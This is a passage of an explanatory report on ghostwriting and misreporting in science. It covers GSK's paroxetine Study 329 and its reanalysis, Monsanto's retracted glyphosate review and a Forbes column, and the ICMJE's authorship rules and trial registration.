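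By the time the article appeared, GSK had two more trials of paroxetine in depressed young people, Studies 377 and 701, and neither had shown a benefit. A paper on Study 377 by Berard (2006) describes Study 329 as "suggestive of efficacy (based on secondary endpoints)", a much weaker conclusion than the one doctors had read in 2001.

In August 2001, a GSK memo to everyone selling Paxil announced "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents and mentioned only the favourable outcomes. When doctors asked about childhood depression, the company replied with letters saying the drug was not approved for children, but these often left out the primary outcome results. Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug “ineffective and unsafe” for teens* (2015) reports that doctors wrote over two million Paxil prescriptions for minors in the same year that an official who reviewed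 the trial called it "a failed trial". Nobody has measured how many of those prescriptions resulted from the article. Its effect on other authors is clearer. Murgatroyd cites a count by Jureidini and McHenry, who by 2008 had found 153 articles that discussed the drug's efficacy in Study 329, of which 68 repeated false claims about it.

### "Emotional lability"

Keller and colleagues reported serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine, five on imipramine and two on placebo. But they classed five of the 11 paroxetine cases as "emotional lability", with "suicidal ideation/gestures" as an example in brackets. The table of common side effects lists "emotional lability" with headache and tremor, without the example. The abstract does not mention suicidal behaviour.

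The term "emotional lability" came from the company's in-house coding system. Clinicians described events in their own words, and company staff then gave each a standard label. According to Jureidini and colleagues, the internal 1998 report shows that all five patients whose emotional lability was rated severe had harmed themselves or reported new suicidal thoughts. Its case summaries describe three more such patients under other labels, bringing the total to at least eight on paroxetine, compared with one on placebo.

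The drafts also came to attribute fewer adverse events to treatment. A paragraph McCafferty wrote in 1999 described worsening depression, emotional lability, headache and hostility as related or possibly related to treatment. In the published version, the only event described as related to paroxetine was one patient's headache. Le Noury and colleagues doubt that such judgements were worth much, because some investigators already knew which drug the patient was taking. One investigator called a suicidal event "definitely related" to treatment in a patient known to be on placebo, reasoning that the treatment had failed to help.

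Keller and colleagues grouped psychiatric events with dizziness and headache as "nervous system" effects, which further blurred the difference between paroxetine and placebo. They counted 115 of these effects on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without dizziness and headache, which were common in every group, the counts are 61 and 15.

### The reanalysis

In 2013 researchers launched the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative, which asks companies to publish or correct misreported trials and encourages independent teams to do so if the companies will not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329 and wrote that the 2001 article reflected "the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors".

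Le Noury and colleagues, who include Jureidini, then reanalysed the trial themselves. GSK had already put its internal report online, and it gave the team electronic data on individual patients. After negotiation, it also gave them access to about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which the clinics had recorded what happened to each patient. The team could view these only through a remote connection, one page at a time, and could not print them. Checking the forms for 93 of the 275 patients took about 1,000 hours, and at least 1,000 pages were missing.

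For efficacy, the team followed the company's own protocol. For patients who dropped out, it carried forward their last score, as the protocol specified, and also used a more modern method for comparison. It first tested whether the three groups differed, and would have compared pairs of groups only if they did. For harms, the team relabelled the clinicians' original descriptions using MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators now use, without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

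| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in HAM-D score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Responders | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Psychiatric adverse events, reanalysis | 103 | 63 | 24 |

Neither efficacy result was significant (p = 0.20 for the fall in score and 0.27 for response). HAM-D scores fell 1.6 points more on paroxetine than on placebo, well short of the four-point difference the planners had wanted. A trial of this size cannot rule out a small benefit, particularly when more than half the placebo patients improved substantially, but it gives no good reason to call the drug effective.

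The harm figures involve more judgement. Part of the rise from five to 11 comes from counting patients as they came off the drug, a period the team thinks the company left out. The team marks one imipramine case and one placebo case as only possible, and says other ways of coding would give different totals. It checked the forms of patients who had dropped out or become suicidal, not a random sample. Two members, Jureidini and David Healy, had worked for plaintiffs in cases over paroxetine. The team published its coding and data tables so that others could test the results. The company's own figures already showed more suicidal behaviour on paroxetine than on placebo.

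Fuller disclosure of who wrote the article would not have revealed any of this. Readers in 2001 could already see that GSK had funded the trial, that two of the authors worked for the company, and that Laden had helped with the text. An acknowledgement that she wrote the first draft might have made them more suspicious, but they would still have read that the extra outcomes were declared in advance. Someone had to compare the article with the protocol to find the switch. Trial registration, which journals later adopted, lets anyone make that comparison. The harms were harder to uncover, because some events that clinicians recorded on the case forms never reached the company's database. In the 93 sets of forms, the team found 23 such events on paroxetine alone, about half of them psychiatric.

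### Attempts at correction

Regulators responded sooner than the journal. The FDA told GSK in October 2002 that its three trials had failed to show that paroxetine worked in depressed children and teenagers. In June 2003 the agency recommended against using the drug in these patients. New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004.

In July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges, including unlawful promotion of Paxil for under-18s, and agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases. Prosecutors also alleged that the company had "participated in preparing, publishing and distributing a misleading medical journal article". The $3 billion also covered other conduct. A year later, GSK still wrote that it did not agree the article was "false, fraudulent or misleading".

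Jureidini and McHenry had asked JAACAP to retract the paper in 2009 or 2010 (Murgatroyd's documents give both dates). According to Murgatroyd, the journal replied that it could not revisit a former editor's decision, and that the process had "conformed to best publication practices prevailing at the time". When Jureidini asked again after the settlement, the journal called the matter "complete". In 2013 a regional branch of the academy that owns the journal demanded a retraction and got no answer. In 2023 Gøtzsche and ten people who had lost a child or spouse to suicide asked for one too. The editor, Douglas Novins, replied that the journal had followed the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, and was "satisfied" that the criticisms did not merit retraction.

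The journal's first reason concerns how an editor reached a decision in 2001, not whether the article is right. A better argument for leaving the article in print is that nobody has shown that the authors invented data, and the reanalysis reproduced the company's efficacy figures exactly. But according to Murgatroyd, COPE's grounds for retraction also include misrepresentation that makes findings unreliable. The abstract's conclusion does not follow from the protocol's outcomes, and the sentence about the primary outcome contradicts the paper's own table. The journal could have corrected that sentence even if it rejected the case for retraction.

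In 2025, Murgatroyd sued the academy and the publisher, Elsevier, arguing that selling the article for $41.50 a copy broke a District of Columbia consumer protection law. On 30 September, JAACAP attached an expression of concern, a notice that an article is in question. It was the first notice of any kind on the paper, which had been cited 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*. The academy called it an interim measure and would not discuss its review. Murgatroyd and Jureidini both credit the lawsuit for the notice. Peter Doshi of the *BMJ*, who founded RIAT, objected that the notice did not specify the concerns.

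A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that Murgatroyd lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown that a journal article is a consumer good. The judge did not rule on whether the article was accurate, and Murgatroyd may file again. In his *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026), he had also asked the US National Library of Medicine to reconsider whether to keep indexing the journal. An article's age alone need not prevent its retraction, since in 2025 another journal retracted a review of the weedkiller glyphosate published in 2000. But by late June 2026, Retraction Watch had reported neither a retraction of the Study 329 paper nor a result from the journal's review.

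## Monsanto's review of glyphosate and its later influence

Study 329 stayed in print for 24 years before its journal attached any notice to it. A review of the weedkiller glyphosate, published a year earlier, stayed in print for 25 years before its journal retracted it, and by then two researchers had traced who cited it and how. Monsanto, the US company that sold glyphosate as Roundup, wanted the same thing from the scientific literature as Wyeth, a favourable assessment that looked independent. Its files also became public through lawsuits by people with cancer, and they describe a similar division of labour. The Wyeth files show little of what happened to the articles after publication, but the record for glyphosate is much better.

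### A reference for Roundup

In April 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published the review under three names: Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College; Robert Kroes, a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht; and Ian Munro, a toxicologist at the Canadian firm Cantox Health Sciences International. None of them worked for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup, as people used it or were likely to use it, "does not pose a health risk to humans". KQED's *Emails reveal Monsanto’s tactics to defend glyphosate against cancer fears* notes that the review credited Monsanto with help in assembling the data but listed none of its employees as authors.

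Monsanto staff treated the review as their own achievement. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes an email of 25 May 2000 from Lisa Drake, who worked in government affairs. Drake listed seven employees to thank for the review and praised their three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". Another executive asked whether eight people who had worked on the papers could have polo shirts with the Roundup logo. Drake expected the review and a companion paper on environmental effects to become "the" reference on Roundup's safety. Monsanto planned to use both papers to defend Roundup and its crops engineered to tolerate the herbicide, and to distinguish Roundup from generic versions.

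Drake did not say who wrote what. "Writing" could have meant summaries of Monsanto's own studies, which the three authors then used. A later email was much more explicit.

### The email of February 2015

In early 2015 Monsanto was waiting for the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, to classify glyphosate. Staff expected the agency to call it a possible or probable cause of cancer, and discussed which papers they wanted published in response. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) quotes a proposal by William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, to save money by hiring outside experts only for the disputed topics, such as studies of exposed people, and to "ghost-write" the sections on exposure, toxicity and genetic damage. Monsanto could add the names of the toxicologists Helmut Greim and either Larry Kier or David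 Kirkland, who would only have to edit the text and "sign their names so to speak". Heydens reminded his colleagues that the company had produced the 2000 review by Williams, Kroes and Munro in the same way.

In March the agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence of cancer in exposed people, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals and strong evidence of damage to DNA. People with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, then sued Monsanto, and the email became public through that litigation in 2017.

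Heydens wrote the email fifteen years after the review, and "so to speak" leaves some room for interpretation. But the review's acknowledgements name Heydens, who was therefore in a position to know, and who cited the review in the email as a precedent that colleagues would remember. The email is also consistent with Drake's message from 2000. However, New York Medical College told *Science* in 2017 that an inquiry had found "no evidence" that Williams had broken the college's policy on signing ghostwritten papers.

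### Citations before and after exposure

Alexander Kaurov, an astrophysicist who now studies scientific discourse at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, published their study of the review in *Environmental Science & Policy* in 2025. They were interested in ghostwriting, and Kaurov told AgFunderNews (*Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*) that the review was "just a random paper" to them. They traced it through academic articles, policy documents and Wikipedia's editing history, using AI to process far more text than they could have read.

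Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* reports that the review is among the most cited 0.1 percent of academic works on glyphosate. Citation counts vary by database. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) gives 614 from Clarivate's Web of Science, while other counts exceed 1,200.

The release of the emails in 2017 made little difference to how people used the review. Nestle (2025), a food policy scholar, quotes the study's abstract, according to which citations in every domain "predominantly appear without caveats, even after the ghost-writing was exposed". It is unclear from this how many of the citing authors knew about the emails. Many probably took the reference from an earlier paper without looking into the review's history.

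Government documents used the review in much the same way. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service cited it when answering whether glyphosate causes cancer or disrupts hormones, and added that such reviews by qualified toxicologists were "the most credible and reliable sources of information". In 2024, seven years after the emails came out, Health New Zealand cited the review in guidelines for public health officers. The citation supported a statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity, which is much less disputed than whether it causes cancer.

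Several Wikipedia editors tried to add notes about the review's origins, but editors of higher standing removed them, arguing that a peer-reviewed journal had published the review and never retracted it. One user described a meeting of farmers in southern France where a man quoted the review to claim that glyphosate doesn't cause cancer and is less dangerous than table salt. The user said farmers treated the review as an excuse not to wear protective equipment. This is one person's anecdote, and the claim about salt may not come from the review.

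The Wikipedia editors were relying on the journal to judge the paper, but the journal had not looked at it again. Martin van den Berg, the co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the request from Kaurov and Oreskes in July 2025 "was actually the first time a complaint came to my desk directly". Kaurov had assumed someone must have asked before, and suspects that "everyone thought that someone else would do it".

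Kaurov and Oreskes also point out that many AI models are trained on Wikipedia, so a claim from the review could reach people who never see the citation, let alone a note about who wrote the review. Kaurov told AgFunderNews that outsiders cannot tell how long a model takes to reflect a correction. Models that search the web can in principle find a retraction notice, but Labenbacher et al. (2026) concluded that freely available AI tools could not reliably detect or flag retracted papers. These findings do not establish how any given model would answer a question about glyphosate, and a model will also have learned from the many reports about the ghostwriting.

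### Citation and influence

The review was cited often but may have changed few regulatory decisions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in its 2016 assessment of glyphosate but told The New Lede that it had "never relied on this specific article" for any conclusion. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that the review and another disputed paper were two of about 700 references it had considered on toxicity to mammals. Regulators also see the manufacturers' original studies, so they need a summary less than farmers or journalists do.

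Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* disagree about the review's influence. Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist at the University of Auckland, thinks the effect on current decisions is "likely minimal". Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, thinks it has probably been significant. He points to a 2016 report to New Zealand's environmental regulator that cited the review and reached a similar conclusion, though the report's author might have reached it anyway. Kaurov and Oreskes measured how widely the review spread, but how much difference it made is harder to establish.

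### The retraction

Van den Berg's investigation took about a month, and the retraction notice appeared online in late November 2025. In the notice, he wrote that Monsanto employees "may have contributed to the writing of the article" without being acknowledged as co-authors, and that it was unclear how much this had influenced the conclusions. Williams, the only surviving author, had not replied to him.

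The notice also pointed out that the review's conclusion that glyphosate did not cause cancer rested solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other studies existed. According to IFLScience's *25 year old paper on controversial glyphosate weedkiller retracted*, van den Berg raised the possibility that Monsanto had made undisclosed payments to the authors. He had "lost confidence in the results and conclusions", but took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

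Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the paper dealt with Monsanto's role properly. It points to the acknowledgements, which thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments and through many other discussions" and named "key personnel" who had given scientific support. Bayer says their involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship". The acknowledgements tell readers that Monsanto took part, but not that its staff had written any of the text.

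### The case for reversing it

In 2026, 66 researchers called for the journal to reinstate the review. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that van den Berg found no fraud or scientific error, and that retracting a paper without either is censorship. They say editors with doubts should have invited a refereed rebuttal. They also object to the delay, since two of the review's three authors had died and could not defend themselves, and criticise van den Berg for apparently not contacting the Monsanto scientists named in the acknowledgements.

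Borgert and colleagues' best argument is that the long-term animal studies listed in the notice belonged to other companies, Monsanto had no right to share them, and the review disclosed the gap. If so, the authors did not hide evidence they had. But they still drew a firm conclusion about safety from the data the manufacturer could give them. According to The New Lede's account of the notice, the review also ignored published research from outside the company.

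Borgert and colleagues add that later assessments, made with access to all the data, reached similar conclusions. Those by regulators in Europe and Japan and by a joint panel of two United Nations agencies carry real weight, but others are open to the same objection as the retracted paper. One is a 2016 review by four "independent expert panels", for which Monsanto had hired a consultancy. Its declaration of interests said that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts before submission. But Krimsky and Gillam quote emails in which Heydens sent the consultancy edits to the draft and marked "what I think should stay, what can go". Gillam worked at the time for U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against the pesticide industry, but the emails are court documents that others can check.

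Bayer also relies on the European Food Safety Authority, which said its experts were "under no illusion" about the links between the authors and industry. In the passage Bayer quotes, the authority said this was because the review acknowledged receiving unpublished studies from Monsanto. That acknowledgment identifies who supplied the data, but the emails are about who wrote the review.

Christopher Borgert, who organised the editorial, is a Florida consultant whose clients have included Monsanto and Bayer. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper*, he called it a "tremendous stretch" to think that the three authors did not own their interpretations, and said that people who know Williams well laugh at the idea of anyone putting words in his mouth. He said he would expect Monsanto staff to have written summaries of the studies for the authors to use. When the interviewer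 read him Heydens's email, he said that if it was accurate, the Monsanto scientists "probably should have been authors" even by the standards of the time. He still would not call it ghostwriting, because the acknowledgements named them. Borgert and the editor therefore disagree partly about the facts and partly about whether an acknowledgement is enough for someone who wrote the text.

Borgert told Undark that Monsanto had no part in the editorial, and that he hoped Bayer or someone else would cover the more than $6,400 he had paid for open access in the journal that first accepted it. After delays, he withdrew it from that journal, and it later appeared in *EXCLI Journal*. The published version lists ten signatories, including Borgert, with recent jobs, consulting work or legal and regulatory roles connected with glyphosate. It also states that AI assembled the authors' summaries into a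 first rough draft, whereas the 2000 review did not tell readers how its first draft was produced.

The critics of the retraction have disclosed more than some people acknowledge, and they also have a fair complaint about the other side. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for the study by Kaurov and Oreskes, and Borgert and colleagues link the fund to litigation campaigns against industry. Neither Kaurov nor Oreskes is a toxicologist, but their study was about citations, which anyone can check.

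An earlier paper in this field had also been retracted without proof of fraud, and in that case Monsanto wanted the retraction. In 2012 *Food and Chemical Toxicology* published a rat study by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues that reported harm from Roundup and from genetically modified maize. Many academic scientists criticised it, as did industry. Krimsky and Gillam quote documents showing that Monsanto staff organised letters asking for its retraction while hiding the company's role, and that the editor had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto for $400 an hour. The journal retracted the study in 2013 as inconclusive, though the editor had found no fraud and said that the results "were not incorrect". That retraction took about a year, while the Williams review was not retracted until eight years after the court released Heydens's email.

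### Whether glyphosate is safe

Readers have less reason to rely on the review because Monsanto staff drafted it. But a ghostwritten paper can still be correct, and the ghostwriting is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer or other harm. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, told the Science Media Centre that the retraction "in no way affects" the many other papers and government reviews that found glyphosate safe at the doses people encounter.

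That evidence remains in dispute. Most regulators consider the product safe when used as directed. The IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive, so its verdict does not directly contradict theirs. Shaw, for example, considers glyphosate a likely human carcinogen but regards the dose from food residues as negligible. He thinks the risk to agricultural workers is significantly greater. A US federal appeals court ordered the EPA to reconsider its preliminary finding that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer.

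Shaw also made one scientific criticism of the review, which is relevant to the claim that nobody has found a flaw in it. The review concentrated on whether glyphosate damages DNA and missed the possibility that the chemical causes cancer in other ways, such as by acting like a hormone. An independent author could easily have made the same omission, so it is weak evidence of company influence.

### Two more reviews

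The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating two more papers that support the safety of glyphosate, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Both appeared in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, one by Kier and Kirkland in 2013 and the other led by Greim in 2015. Kaurov considers them more important for regulation than the retracted review, and notes that a 2018 EPA document cites both. As of mid-June 2026, the publisher had not announced a result.

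The evidence is weaker for the 2013 paper than for the other. The February 2015 email suggests using the names of Greim, Kier and Kirkland on a future paper, but does not describe how they wrote earlier ones. Kirkland told Retraction Watch that the 2013 paper "was not ghostwritten" and that he had thought it important to ignore suggestions from the manufacturers.

In an August 2015 memo, the Monsanto scientist David Saltmiras wrote in a list of his activities that he "ghost wrote" the Greim paper. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" because the byline lists Saltmiras as a Monsanto employee. If the memo is accurate, the other authors may have been guest authors, though one of them, Christian Strupp, says they stand by the paper's integrity.

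Greim and the journal's current editor-in-chief, Peter Boogaard, signed the editorial defending the Williams review. The publisher's ethics team, not the journal, is running the inquiry.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, told the news agency AFP that there are surely many such papers, but that they are "very difficult to unearth" without going deep into litigation.

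### A column in Forbes

Monsanto also drafted an opinion piece. In 2015, after the IARC verdict, it asked Henry Miller, a fellow of the Hoover Institution at Stanford and a prominent supporter of genetically modified crops, whether he would write about the subject. Hakim (2017) reported in the New York Times article *Monsanto's Sway Over Research Is Seen in Disclosed Emails* that Miller asked the company for a draft. A Monsanto executive sent him a "still quite rough draft" as "a good start for your magic", according to U.S. Right to Know's *Why Forbes deleted Kavin Senapathy's articles*. A few days later the text, which attacked the scientists on the IARC panel, appeared largely unchanged on the Forbes website under Miller's name.

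Miller's views on the subject were well known, but the column, unlike the review, did not acknowledge any help from Monsanto. Readers had no way of knowing that the company selling glyphosate had supplied the argument. A column also allowed a response to the IARC within weeks or months, while a journal article might have taken a year.

Opinion pages have long accepted some ghostwriting. Physics Today cites a 2011 Guardian commentary that complained that the media "give a pass to the rich and powerful" for signing work they did not write. Readers of a politician's article probably assume that the politician's staff helped. But Miller's draft came from Monsanto, which had billions of dollars at stake in the subject of the column.

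Forbes removed the column after the emails came out in 2017. It also removed at least one article by another contributor, Kavin Senapathy, that criticised Monsanto for ghostwriting safety reviews. Miller continued to publish elsewhere. Malkan's *Monsanto's fingerprints all over Newsweek's hit on organic food* reports that Newsweek ran an article under his name the following January that called the campaign for organic food "a deceitful, expensive scam".

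## Authorship rules and trial registration in medical journals

Medical editors had rules against undisclosed authorship long before the Wyeth, GSK and Monsanto files became public. Since 2005, the leading journals have also refused to publish clinical trials that were not registered in advance. Authorship rules rely on what authors tell a journal about themselves, while registration creates a dated public record that anyone can compare with the published article. There is better evidence that registration had an effect than that authorship rules did, though it is weaker than the best-known study of registration suggests.

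### What the authorship rules require

An author must meet all four of the ICMJE's conditions. The committee added the fourth, accountability for the whole article, after 2011. Under its rules, raising money, general supervision of a research group, or help with the writing does not by itself qualify someone for authorship.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors leaves enforcement to others. Authors decide among themselves who qualifies for authorship, and if they cannot agree, their institution, not the journal editor, should investigate. This procedure suits disputes over credit, but ghostwriting rarely leads to one, because the writer gets a fee, the guest author gets a publication and the company gets its article.

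A byline does not show what each person did, so the ICMJE also encourages journals to publish statements listing each author's contribution. The committee acknowledges that these statements do not settle how much work qualifies someone as an author. It used to keep a public list of journals that claimed to follow its recommendations, but ICMJE (2025) announced that it had stopped in April 2025 because many of the journals did not follow them and it could not verify the claims.

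According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011), the editors of *Neurology*, Patricia Baskin and Robert Gross, required any medical writer who wrote the first draft or answered the reviewers to be listed as an author, with full disclosure. DesignWrite's staff did both for Wyeth, so the rule would have required listing them as authors.

Drug makers and their writers also have their own code, Good Publication Practice, first published in 2003. The International Society for Medical Publication Professionals (ISMPP), which represents people who plan and write company-sponsored papers, oversaw new editions in 2009, 2015 and 2022, according to Medical Writing's *2022 update to good publication practice guidelines* (2022). The current edition is *Good Publication Practice (GPP) Guidelines for Company-Sponsored Biomedical Research* (DeTora, Toroser and colleagues, 2022). Seven of its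 12 authors worked for drug makers or medical communication companies.

The code takes the ICMJE criteria as its default. It asks companies and authors to agree everyone's role in writing before work on a manuscript starts, which would rule out Wyeth's practice of finishing a text and then asking who its author would be. Authors should see enough of the data to answer for the paper, and the paper should disclose who funded it and the sponsor's role. Companies should keep auditable records and audit themselves regularly. But the code is voluntary, and it covers only journals, scientific meetings and material that accompanies them. It does not cover a magazine column drafted by a company, like the one Monsanto wrote for Henry Miller.

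The code's wording on payment has caused confusion. ISMPP's *GPP 2022 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company may pay authors a market rate for time spent on a publication. The society would replace the phrase "payment for authorship" with "payment for guest authorship", meaning a very generous fee for the name of an expert who does not qualify as an author. The distinction makes sense, since companies pay their own scientists without disqualifying them as authors. However, it depends on whether the expert qualifies, which the company and the expert decide between themselves. Some academics took the 2022 wording as an entitlement to payment, and one question on the society's page comes from a company whose authors had started to demand money.

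### Guest and ghost authors in 1996 and 2008

Two surveys of leading journals are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the authorship rules. *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* (Flanagin, Carey, Fontanarosa and colleagues, 1998) used a confidential questionnaire to survey corresponding authors whose articles were published in 1996. Joseph Wislar, a survey researcher at the American Medical Association, and three editors of its journal, *JAMA*, including Annette Flanagin, surveyed authors whose articles were published in 2008. Both surveys asked about one specific article and counted anyone who had contributed substantially without being named as a ghost author, whether or not a company was involved, so the counts include omitted statisticians as well as hired writers.

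| | 1996 articles | 2008 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Journals in both surveys | *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *JAMA*, *New England Journal of Medicine* | The same three |
| Journals in one survey only | *American Journal of Cardiology*, *American Journal of Medicine*, *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* | *Lancet*, *Nature Medicine*, *PLoS Medicine* |
| Replies | 809 of 1,179 (69%) | 630 of about 900 (70%) |
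| Articles with guest authors | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Articles with ghost authors | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Articles with either or both | 29% | 21% |

Guest authorship hardly changed, but ghost authorship fell by about a third, a statistically significant drop. Even so, in *Honorary and ghost authorship*, an editorial on the results, Baskin and Gross (2011) judged that the problem had "not substantially declined".

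The change in which journals were surveyed could explain much of the fall. In 1996 the share of articles with ghost authors ranged from 7% to 16% depending on the journal, a wider gap than the difference between the two surveys' overall results. The three journals included only in the first survey were smaller and published supplements, and ghost authors were more common in their reviews than in those of the large journals. One of the three, the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, published John Eden's ghostwritten paper on progestins in 2003. The second survey covered only journals with the highest citation scores, where marketing teams may find it hardest to place articles.

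The surveys also give little support to contribution statements. In 2008, journals that made authors detail their contributions had as many guest and ghost authors as journals that did not. An earlier comparison suggests that the design of the form may matter more than its existence. *Authorship Criteria and Disclosure of Contributions* (2004) checked published contributions in three journals against the ICMJE criteria and found that 21.5% of authors in *Annals of Internal Medicine* did not qualify, compared with 9.5% in the *BMJ* and 0.5% in *JAMA*. The three journals used different forms, and the gap is more likely to reflect how clearly each form showed which answers an author needed to give than how scrupulous the authors were.

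Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024), in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, combined 19 surveys about guest authors. When researchers read the ICMJE authorship criteria and then judged their co-authors, 18% reported a guest author on the paper. When researchers listed what each co-author had done and the surveyors applied the criteria, the figure was 51%. The reviewers rated their confidence in every result as low or critically low, and fewer than half of those approached replied in all but two of the surveys.

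Outside medicine, *And the credit goes to …* (2022) surveyed social scientists and found ghost authors on 64 of 1,878 papers (3.4%) and guest authors on 43%. Few companies have a reason to commission social science papers, so most of these ghost authors were presumably colleagues who were not credited. Medical surveys also count uncredited colleagues as ghost authors, so a fall in their totals does not necessarily mean that company ghostwriting has declined.

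### Why self-reports miss concealment

A survey of authors relies on answers from the people who would have concealed the ghostwriting. *JAMA* was one of the journals in the 2008 survey, and three *JAMA* editors helped to run it, so some authors were in effect answering the journal that had published them. The Scholarly Kitchen notes that respondents may not be candid about a stigmatized practice, and the 30% who did not reply may include those with the most to hide. A guest author may also not know the answer. Barbara Sherwin, for example, says she thought the DesignWrite supervisor who handled her review worked for the journal.

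Lisa Bero, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, told Inside Higher Ed that general authorship policies miss ghostwriting, and that a journal has to ask outright whether someone ghostwrote the article. A guest author who wants to hide a ghostwriter would have to lie in answer to a direct question, but may think the statement on a general form is roughly true.

Researchers can avoid these problems by using documents that predate publication. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson et al., 2007) compared the protocols of company-initiated trials with the articles that followed. The study counted a ghost author whenever someone who had written the protocol, done the statistical analysis or written the manuscript was missing from the byline. Wager (2007) reports in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians* that 75% of the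 44 trials met this definition. That is about seven times the rate authors had admitted to in 1996, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 44 trials all came from companies, while the surveys covered every kind of article. Most of the missing people were company statisticians rather than hired writers. Leaving out the statistician is serious, since that person often decides how to present the result, but it is not the same practice as commissioning a review and finding someone to sign it.

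In a survey of two professional associations, medical writers reported that journals had failed to acknowledge 42% of their contributions in 2008, down from 62% in 2005. These percentages apply only to papers on which a professional writer worked, and nobody knows how many those are. The Scholarly Kitchen first presented the result as the share of all articles that were ghostwritten, and a reader corrected it. The fall is encouraging, but the survey covered only members of associations that promote acknowledgement, who are probably the writers most likely to insist on it.

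*Ghostwriters in the scientific world* (2018) cites six surveys whose estimates of possible ghostwriting range from 0.9% to 24.1%. Nobody knows how common company ghostwriting was before the rules tightened, or how common it is now.

### How the criteria can hide control

Alastair Matheson, the former ghostwriter, argues that even perfect compliance with the ICMJE authorship criteria would not solve the problem. Medical Xpress' *Ghostwriting remains a fundamental problem in the medical literature* (2011) summarises his view that the criteria let companies exaggerate what named academics did and play down what commercial writers did.

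Suppose a company wants doctors to worry more about a disease its new drug treats. It chooses the topic and the message, and hires a writer to prepare an outline. A professor comments on the outline, suggests changes to the draft, approves the final text and accepts responsibility for it. The professor can plausibly claim to meet all four conditions for authorship. The writer drafted every paragraph but cannot claim to have helped conceive the article, so the acknowledgements thank the writer for "editorial assistance" and the company is listed as a source of funding. These disclosures are accurate and satisfy the journal's rules, but the article still looks like the professor's idea.

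Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry (2012), in *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, add that the author's final approval means little if the company has already checked that the manuscript meets its marketing goals. The ICMJE rules base authorship on contributions to a text, but a company's influence lies mostly in deciding that the text should exist.

Matheson proposes that journals give "origination" the same weight as authorship and contribution, so that readers learn who started the project. But nearly all sponsored research, including good research, originates with its sponsor in some sense, so readers might come to ignore the label. Origination can also be as easy to misreport as authorship. Still, who started a project is a simpler question than whether a contribution was "substantial", and company emails, if they surface, would usually answer it.

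The ICMJE has not adopted this proposal, but it has begun to address the problem of control. Since January 2026, its recommendations have included a section on authors' access to data. When academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and been able to take part in the analysis, and the research contract should guarantee access. Aubrey Blumsohn could have cited such a rule when Procter & Gamble refused him the key to his own trial data. It would not have helped readers of Wyeth's reviews, because those reviews contained no new data.

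### Trial registration

Trial registration is meant to expose switched outcomes like those in Study 329. In August 2004, GSK settled the New York attorney general's suit over paroxetine by paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post summaries of its trials online, a first step towards registration. A month later, the ICMJE announced that its journals would require registration.

Under the policy, ICMJE journals would consider a trial that began on or after 1 July 2005 only if its investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Investigators could still register trials that were already under way. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of trials on the US government's register rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in the months around the deadline.

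The current rule, set out in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, is to record 24 items of information, including the primary outcome, in a free public register by the time the first patient consents. It covers devices, surgery and behavioural treatments as well as drugs. Its main purpose is to stop researchers from publishing only the trials or outcomes that turned out well. The committee points out that registering a trial when submitting the manuscript doesn't prevent this, because by then the investigators know the results.

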